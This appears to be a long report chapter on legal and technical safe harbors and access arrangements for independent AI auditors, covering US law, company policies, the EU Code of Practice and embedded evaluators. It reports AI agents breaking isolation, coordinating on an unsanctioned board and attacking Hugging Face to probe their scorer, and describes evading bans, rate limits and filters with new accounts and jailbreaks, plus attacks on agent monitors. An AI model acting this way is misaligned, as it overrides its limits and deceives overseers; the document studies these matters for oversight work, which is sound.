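Auditors need both a legal safe harbor, which protects them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbor, which protects their accounts from suspension. A developer that promises only not to sue can still end a study of whether its model will help with fraud by closing the auditor's account three months in. If the developer promises only to keep the account open, a university's lawyers may still refuse to approve the study, because the developer could sue when the results come out.

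### What US law already protects

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It allows criminal charges and civil lawsuits. Auditors who use their own API keys have some authorisation, so the question is whether breaking a usage policy exceeds it.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not if they use permitted access for a bad purpose. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act, and said that breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself to justify charges. The policy doesn't protect someone who looks for flaws in order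 to extort a company, even if they call it research.

This policy helps alignment auditors less than it helps people who look for software bugs. The department defines good-faith research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a model's tendency to flatter its users may not count as either. The policy also does not affect civil claims (Mondaq, *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*), so a developer could still sue. The statement about terms of service is more useful to auditors because it applies whatever they are testing for.

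Copyright law raises a separate problem because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The government considers exemptions every three years. One petitioner asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against it, and the Library of Congress agreed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*.

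The Copyright Office concluded that the researchers didn't need an exemption, because their methods don't appear to break section 1201:

| Obstacle | How researchers get past it | The Copyright Office's view |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban | Using valid login details isn't circumvention |
| Rate limit | Wait longer between requests | This is closer to complying with the limit |
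| Filters and safety training | Write jailbreak prompts | The system processes these like any other prompts |

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed this reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* because it suggests that common ways of testing AI models are legal under section 1201. A court could still disagree.

The Copyright Office also found that the real obstacle was developers' control over their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. In support, it quoted a warning from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) that legal protection doesn't prevent account suspensions.

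### What researchers told Longpre and colleagues

Longpre and colleagues are 23 researchers, including Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned. They collected problems from informal discussions among themselves and with others who evaluate AI models.

Fear of suspension affects which tests researchers run. They often need the same account for other projects, so many of them wait until someone else has tried a type of test without being suspended, and then go no further than that person did. Some choose milder topics, or test text when images or tool use would reveal more.

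The same fear affects what researchers publish. Without clear guidance on whether to release the prompts that exposed a flaw, some share their findings only with close contacts. Other teams then can't reproduce the work, and the public learns about the flaw late or not at all.

Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programs. Applicants without connections might never hear back. This matters for the independence of audits because a researcher who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. In a later talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some researchers may worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies.

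Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the suspensions were justified.

They also compared the policies of seven companies as of early 2024:

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for blocks | Offers appeals |
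|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and "academic model safety research" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Meta | Security only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but allows stress tests if the tester reports the results | No | No | No |

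Some of this is out of date. Anthropic now accepts appeals, and its API gives a category for many refusals. OpenAI's entry changed before publication because the company added model safety research to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the proposal. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes make such a promise voluntarily.

### The two commitments

Under the proposed legal commitment, a developer would not sue or threaten to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, give up any claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its own terms that prohibit the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make known that the research was in good faith.

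Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the developer not be the sole judge of good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. The commitment they propose covers only civil claims. No company can exempt researchers from criminal law, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even for research.

The technical commitment is weaker. The developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any that it had penalised wrongly. It couldn't restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. It would also have to offer timely, independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process.

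In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, and promptly report what they find. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Developers could let universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. Each organisation would get its own API keys, approve its own researchers, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. Meta has used a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

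Alternatively, the developer could keep control of access but commit to a fair appeal. Longpre and colleagues sketch how this might work:

1. Before testing, the researcher registers the API key, the people involved, their institution, the timeline, and the topics that would break the usage policy.
2. If the developer's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. Without one, they can suspend the account.
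3. If there is one, they check that the institution is a recognised one, that the flagged requests match the plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's institution.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

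Registration would probably help a university team a great deal. The developer would already have the research plan when it found the alarming prompts, so the team wouldn't have to explain its intentions afterwards. But an audit can change direction quickly. If the plan is about accounting and an auditor agent finds on the second day that the target model behaves strangely in medical scenarios, the most interesting requests will no longer match the plan. Registrations would therefore need to be broad or easy to amend.

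The test for a recognised institution is harder to fix. Southen worked as an independent artist, so this process might not have prevented the best-documented suspension of a researcher. Delegation has a similar problem, because it makes a university answerable for misuse. If OpenAI complains about one student, an administrator may find it easier to withdraw the student's key than to defend the study.

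### Does the argument work?

The case for a safe harbor depends on four premises:

1. Independent testing often breaks developers' usage policies.
2. Fear of punishment stops researchers from running some of these tests.
3. The threat of punishment deters honest researchers more than attackers.
4. Developers can tell honest researchers from attackers at an acceptable cost.

Testing whether a model will cooperate with misuse often breaks usage policies. A sabotage audit like Souly and colleagues' would gain little from a safe harbor under Anthropic's rules, but even a test for flattery might need one under OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing".

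There is some evidence that fear deters researchers, but it is limited. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample consists of people who chose to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on the idea. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that many studies of commercial models had gone ahead without apparent trouble. But one of the studies it examined, *MasterKey*, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension. Published studies also understate deterrence because they don't include the work researchers abandoned.

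More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The letter shows that many people in the field consider the problem serious, but not how many tests they have avoided. A survey of which planned experiments researchers had dropped, and why, would be much better evidence.

The claim that punishment deters honest researchers more than attackers is plausible. Attackers expect to lose accounts and can open others under false names. University researchers publish under their own names, so their rule-breaking is easy to prove, and a ban may disrupt several projects. Suspensions still hinder attackers somewhat, though, and a safe harbor could remove that obstacle for any who qualified.

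An account protected from suspension could give an attacker many more attempts at a jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in 1,000, and the developer flags every attempt and suspends ordinary accounts after 50. An attacker with one ordinary account has about a 5% chance of success before losing it. With a protected account, the attacker could make 3,000 attempts and have a 95% chance. Matching that would take about 60 ordinary accounts.

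The developer therefore has to be strict about who qualifies. In the earlier example of 10,000 attackers and 50 auditors, if all the auditors registered and one attacker in 200 also got through, half the protected accounts would belong to attackers. To keep attackers below 10% of the group, the developer could let in at most five. Checking applicants' institutions would probably achieve this, since most attackers can't get a professor to vouch for them, but a form that anyone could fill in wouldn't.

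The harm from mistakenly protecting an attacker also depends on which safeguards the safe harbor turns off. Under the proposed commitment, the developer promises not to penalise the account but can leave its safety classifiers on. An attacker with a protected account would get more attempts but still face the filters. If protection also removed the filters, one mistake could give someone detailed help with a weapon. Developers can therefore reasonably protect many accounts from suspension while removing filters for only a few evaluators.

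The argument for a safe harbor is strongest for identifiable researchers who want to keep an ordinary account and are willing to register. It is much weaker for anonymous testers, because the developer can judge them only by their prompts.

### Three difficult testers

Longpre and colleagues propose letting researchers investigate behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, which should cover an auditor who tests whether a model can be made to print its hidden reasoning. But they concede that wider access is in tension with protecting developers' intellectual property, and reasoning traces are valuable to competitors. A sensible rule would protect a small number of attempts and a prompt report, but not the collection of 10,000 traces for an audit. An auditor who needs that many is asking for more access, whereas a safe harbor only protects people from punishment for using the access they have.

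Biosecurity creates a different problem because an auditor who tests whether a model will give real help with making a pathogen will end up with dangerous instructions if it does. Waiting 90 days before publishing works well for a software bug because the company can fix the bug in the meantime, but instructions for growing a virus would be just as dangerous after the wait. The auditor should be able to keep the account, but only if there is an agreed plan for storing the outputs and the auditor publishes only how often the model helped. For the most dangerous topics, a developer could reasonably insist on approving the test beforehand.

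The hardest tester to judge is a competitor who claims to be an evaluator, because the developer can't see what the competitor does with the replies. An honest audit for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations may need 30,000 transcripts, which are also a useful training set. Excluding competitors altogether would still be a mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI learned useful things from testing each other's models in 2025. A safe harbor could instead require competitors to promise not to train on the replies and to justify their sample size, but it would depend largely on the developer's ability to sue if they broke the promise.

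### Later proposals and HackerOne's framework

A year after the proposal, the companies had changed little. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which treats safe harbor as one part of a system for reporting flaws. They want researchers to use a standard report form and follow shared rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programs that accept many types of flaw and protect the people who report them. A shared body would pass reports on to every company affected. Such a body would be particularly useful for AI because a jailbreak or a failure of honesty found in one company's model may well exist in others, and researchers now have to contact each company separately.

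HackerOne (2026), whose platform connects companies with security researchers, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. Organisations that adopt this standard statement give testers authorisation and legal protection. According to CyberScoop, it extends to AI safety and unintended behaviours that can affect security.

That scope suits alignment auditors better than the scope of a typical security policy. IBM (2025), for example, protects people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability", wording nearly identical to the Justice Department's. An auditor who found that an IBM model cheats on programming tests might struggle to show that this is a security flaw.

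HackerOne's framework protects a researcher only if the company under test adopts it. Even then, the company could still suspend the researcher's account unless it separately promised not to. Some security policies address this. GitHub, for example, promises not to pursue people for good-faith violations of its bug bounty rules and gives them a limited exemption from its site policies.

### The EU Code's ban on retaliation

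The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the strongest wording. Its safety chapter is a voluntary way for the few companies with the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. In Measure 3.5, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories promise they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation against the independent external evaluators" for testing the models or publishing the results.

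The promise covers both halves of a safe harbor. Measure 3.5 doesn't define technical retaliation, but closing an evaluator's account over a critical paper would surely count. It is less clear whether slower service or a stricter filter would count.

Evaluators keep this protection as long as they meet five conditions. They must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
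- intentionally access or misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law
- intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure

The company can't use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk. The limit is much shorter than the 90 days common in security research. Signatories also agree not to train their models on an evaluator's tests without permission, which addresses the worry that a developer will teach its next model to pass them.

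Alignment findings appear to be within scope, because the measure covers a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities, and the Code counts loss of control over AI among its main risks. A test for sabotage or deception fits well, but one for mild flattery might not, because the Code is concerned with large-scale risks.

The main weakness is that this protection probably doesn't cover an academic with a customer account. The ban on retaliation follows a passage about evaluators whom the company has selected and given free access under its published criteria, and "the independent external evaluators" most naturally means those people. They are also less likely to lose access for testing, since the company has invited them to test. The promise still matters to them when they publish, because the company might then want to drop a critic. But Measure 3.5 names no body to which an evaluator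 could complain.

### American bills with the same name

In American AI bills, "safe harbor" often means protection for developers, not testers. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would protect developers from certain lawsuits if they publish information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill could give auditors more information, but it wouldn't protect their accounts.

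California's SB 813 would have set up voluntary testing by independent panels. It failed to pass in 2025, and its backers planned to introduce a revised version in 2026, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. Here too, the legal protection would have gone to companies that took part. Such a law could increase outside testing, but mainly by organisations that companies had agreed to work with.

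Voluntary promises to the US government have been too vague to help much. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report "issues and vulnerabilities". The Federation of American Scientists wrote almost a year later that few had done so, and that the companies mostly rewarded people for finding security flaws.

### Where developers stand in late 2026

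No leading developer appears to offer ordinary API customers a clear safe harbor for alignment research. Their most relevant commitments and rules date from different years, and some may have changed:

| Developer | Position on uninvited testers | Clearly protects alignment research? | EU Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbor for "academic model safety research" (2024), but a ban on "unsolicited safety testing" (2026) | No, because the two conflict | Signed |
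| Anthropic | Safe harbor for security research (2024); bypassing guardrails needs prior authorisation (2026) | No | Signed |
| Google | No safe harbor (early 2024); possible exceptions for scientific purposes (December 2024) | No | Signed |
| xAI | Exception for its official red team and people with permission (2025) | No | Signed |
| Meta | Safe harbor for security and privacy flaws in Llama 2 (early 2024) | No | Declined to sign in 2025 |

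OpenAI's position is the most confusing. If its safe harbor still waives conflicting terms, a university researcher could argue that the ban on uninvited testing doesn't apply to them. An evaluator at a nonprofit would have a weaker argument, because the safe harbor mentions academic research. Both would be wise to get OpenAI's answer in writing before starting.

An auditor who accidentally breaks Anthropic's rule on guardrails can't rely on a safe harbor meant for security research, particularly if Anthropic alone still decides who acted in good faith.

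A developer could improve on this with a short policy. In early 2024, a single sentence in Cohere's usage policy allowed intentional stress tests and adversarial attacks, provided that testers immediately reported any output that broke Cohere's rules and used that output only to document the test. The reporting rule would need adjusting for large audits, where one study might produce hundreds of such outputs, but a summary at the end could serve the same purpose.

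## Researcher access programs and negotiated access

A safe harbor would protect only the access auditors already have. To read reasoning traces, test without filters or see a model before release, they need the developer to give them access that ordinary customers don't get. Developers do this for some outsiders, with arrangements ranging from a small grant of credits to a desk in the company's office.

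### Credits and relaxed filters

The smallest step up from a customer account is a grant of API credits. As of 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000, and Anthropic ran a similar program for work on safety and alignment. At the earlier estimate of $1.50 for a 30-turn audit of Claude Opus 5.5, $1,000 pays for about 670 audits. Credits help a doctoral student with no budget, but they don't reveal the model's reasoning, restore prefill or remove a filter.

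Other schemes relax the filters for users the developer has vetted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak do this for cybersecurity. They could help someone build a test like UK AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks. But an auditor who studies flattery or dishonest accounting has no use for a looser cybersecurity filter. Even in a hacking scenario, an auditor might see more attacks without learning why the model made them.

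### Testing a model before release

Under pre-release testing agreements, evaluators get access to a model before customers do, and sometimes to its reasoning traces, as METR did with GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that the published evaluation omitted some longer extracts from the traces, details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report, but that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

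METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement before the model's release in September 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The test examined whether the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR said it hadn't assessed the model's alignment, so the fact that an independent group tested Opus 5.5 doesn't mean the group looked for deception or sabotage.

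Reuters has seen a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

### Reading the developer's private evidence

Some evaluators check the developer's own evidence instead of testing the model themselves. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has let METR read a private version.

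*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August 2026 report, which differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

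METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. API queries could not have revealed the difference between the two versions of the report.

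A review can also lead the developer to correct its report. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published this review together with an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and explained how the two differed. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private.

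These examples concern the pace of research rather than alignment, but METR's *Updates* also lists an October 2026 review of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The same page describes two tests of the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A customer can't attack these systems because they monitor agents that run inside the company.

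### What investigators found after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research investigated and published their findings on August 26. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other, but the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

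An API customer couldn't have discovered this, since the message board and the transcripts existed only in OpenAI's records. The agents' reasoning was particularly important for the finding about motive. If the agents had attacked only to get the answers, OpenAI could have expected the attacks to stop once it locked the answers away. But a model that tries to find out how it is being scored might cause problems even in evaluations that have no answer key to steal.

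A customer would also have struggled to provoke the same behaviour. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. If an agent attacked in half of all runs inside OpenAI, the rate in the product would be below 1 in 200, and a customer would need at least 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. Each run would involve a single agent, without hundreds of others to exchange messages with.

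Even the investigators had trouble getting the evidence. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. The Indian Express reported that they noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access OpenAI ultimately gave them.

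Outsiders have good reason to believe the main findings because they embarrassed the company that supplied the evidence. It is harder to know what the investigators might have found if they had received complete transcripts on the first day.

In July, METR had set out how such investigations should work. Besides reading transcripts, investigators would interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. This would help them tell whether an incident was a one-off failure or a sign of a wider tendency, which alignment auditors also want to know.

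### Anthropic's three tiers

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give METR this kind of access. The company said that it couldn't publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish their own conclusions.

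METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing, which a Reuters story carried by NDTV describes:

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrow investigation | More information | Similar to an employee's |
| Publication | Needs Anthropic's approval | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Redactions | Covered by the approval requirement | Anthropic can require them, and the evaluator can dispute them publicly | Similar to the second tier |
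| Evaluator named in October 2026 | SecureBio | None | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after the current review, so evaluators may be able to get more of both as they gain the company's trust.

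Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic defines this access by comparison with its own teams' access, not by listing features such as raw reasoning or log-probabilities. Its risk assessors can presumably read the full reasoning and test models without the filters applied to customers. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture could rule out some white-box work, although an evaluator can use a tool that someone else has built for a network without having a full description of it.

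Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. CNA gives customer data, privileged material and certain details of model architecture as examples. METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Suppose METR discovers that a model hid failed tests during training and traces this to a confidential feature of the model's architecture. METR could report the behavior, say that Anthropic had removed the explanation, and argue that the explanation should be public. Readers would know that METR and Anthropic disagreed but couldn't judge who was right.

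### How much Anthropic has redacted

Three weeks later, METR published another study of Anthropic, which was extensively redacted. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the company's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that their data covered several unreleased models, which METR refers to by codenames such as Model 2 and Model 3.

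METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

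Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, and publishing everything could increase the risk that METR was studying. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust its judgement where a second opinion would be most useful. For example, TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration, so readers can't examine it.

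The acceleration study doesn't show how the third tier will work in practice. McCandlish said that the study began well before the embedded program and is separate from it. The study's rules let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR might have been able to publish more under the narrower categories that Anthropic announced in October, but a lot depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets terms such as "model architecture".

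### The dispute over publication

Anthropic promised not to veto METR's findings after a disagreement with evaluators over who would control their reports. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one of them.

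Both companies disputed parts of this account, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. This distinction matches the tiers Anthropic announced a week later. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

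By mid-October, both companies had publicly accepted that experienced evaluators should reach their own conclusions. What counts as confidential remained unresolved. Details of how a developer trained a model may be among its most valuable secrets and also the best evidence of why the model deceives people.

OpenAI has promised embedded evaluators too. In September, it said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, and developers could protect sensitive information. The principles are sensible, but they leave OpenAI free to offer much less than Anthropic has given METR.

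### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's first named partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. The work will include alignment assessments and tests of models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

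*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

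Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may well not depend on Anthropic's money, but it has an interest in their joint business, which would probably suffer if Accenture published a finding that Claude deceives its users. Strict publication rules would help, as would a second evaluator with no commercial ties to Anthropic who could examine the same evidence.

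METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. According to METR's *Featured Research*, developers give it access and free tokens, so it still depends on them for access, which donors can't provide.

### What standards and laws require

Few rules specify how much access an evaluator should get. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The required access therefore depends on the claim being tested. An ordinary account may be enough to show that a chatbot flatters its users, but not that a model isn't sandbagging, which UK AISI's team struggled to establish even with the weights.

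The EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues translate these into their access levels AL1 to AL3. For time, the Code gives a figure of at least 20 business days, far longer than UK AISI and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Measure 3.5 of the Code, which contains the ban on retaliation, could help outside auditors more than any other published commitment. It covers models already on the market. Signatories promise an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its reasoning traces, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An auditor with all of this access could test the public model, read why it acted as it did, and check how much of its good behaviour came from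 its safeguards. The measure doesn't mention prefill or log-probabilities.

But the company decides who gets this access. It has to publish criteria for applicants, but it can set different criteria for each kind of access and decide how many evaluators are enough. It can also withhold access if it considers the model as safe as one whose risks it has already assessed. A university team that meets the criteria would have a strong case for being chosen, but the company would not have to choose it.

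American commitments are weaker. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation as one of four measures but doesn't specify how evaluators should carry it out. California's SB 53, signed a year earlier, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't entitle auditors to any access.

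Lawmakers could go further, as they have in other industries. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point out in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all relevant data. They suggest that national authorities accredit AI evaluators. This would reduce the developer's influence over who evaluates its models, if the law also gave accredited evaluators a right of access.

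Evaluators have proposed their own terms. The open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, also calls for broad access, control over findings, and protection from retaliation. In October, METR added that evaluators should be able to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and tell readers about any limits on their access.

### Dependence on the audited company

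Evaluators who want to be given access again have a reason to criticise a developer less harshly. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

METR sent each of the four companies in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval. But METR has been unusually open about how its need for good relationships influenced the project. It gave companies a "silent exit" option, apparently a chance to withdraw without publicity, and set a high bar for challenging redactions. It also avoided inviting safety comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

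Leaving out weak and irrelevant criticism seems fair, since a careful evaluator should do that anyway. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a customer choosing between two models, or a government deciding which company to inspect first, would want them. METR and Redwood similarly admitted that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face investigation.

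These pressures don't make the findings worthless. METR has publicly said that Anthropic understated its acceleration and that one of its risk reports was inadequately supported, and an evaluator intent on pleasing Anthropic would be unlikely to say either. The bigger concern is what evaluators omit, because readers can't see it. An auditor with an ordinary account has less evidence but also less reason to withhold criticism, because it has only the account to lose.

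### Six people inside a large company

Embedded access is also scarce. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has compared its arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

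A small team can still find important problems: one METR employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks. But a small team would need to examine much more before it could reassure anyone that no serious problems remained. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic than Krell and hoped other developers would adopt the same arrangement. That would require many more qualified evaluators, and METR already supplies staff for much of the published work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

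Some security measures would make the shortage worse. Developers worry that embedded staff could take secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another would have the developer's employees observe evaluators as they work. This would conflict with METR's request for private interviews, and a researcher may not want to describe a safety problem while a colleague from another department listens.

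Giving evaluators more access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with access to safety classifiers would learn how to bypass them, and that one with a helpful-only model could use it for a cyberattack. People who review several companies could also pass on know-how unintentionally. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

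METR limits what its own staff know by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026). Charnock and colleagues recommend similar controls on the developer's side, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of what each evaluator opened. These measures seem better than banning evaluators from working for several companies, because they limit leaks without reducing the number of evaluators.

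### Deeper tools without the weights

Developers could serve more auditors through structured access, using special APIs like those Casper and colleagues suggest. An auditor submits a test, and the developer's server runs it on the model and returns only an agreed result. Tlaie and Farrell call the most flexible version "de facto white-box" access.

Take a deception probe like those in UK AISI's sandbagging game. When the model reads a transcript, its activations at one point in the network form a list of d numbers, h(1) to h(d). The probe has a weight for each of them and computes a score:

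s = w(1)h(1) + w(2)h(2) + … + w(d)h(d)

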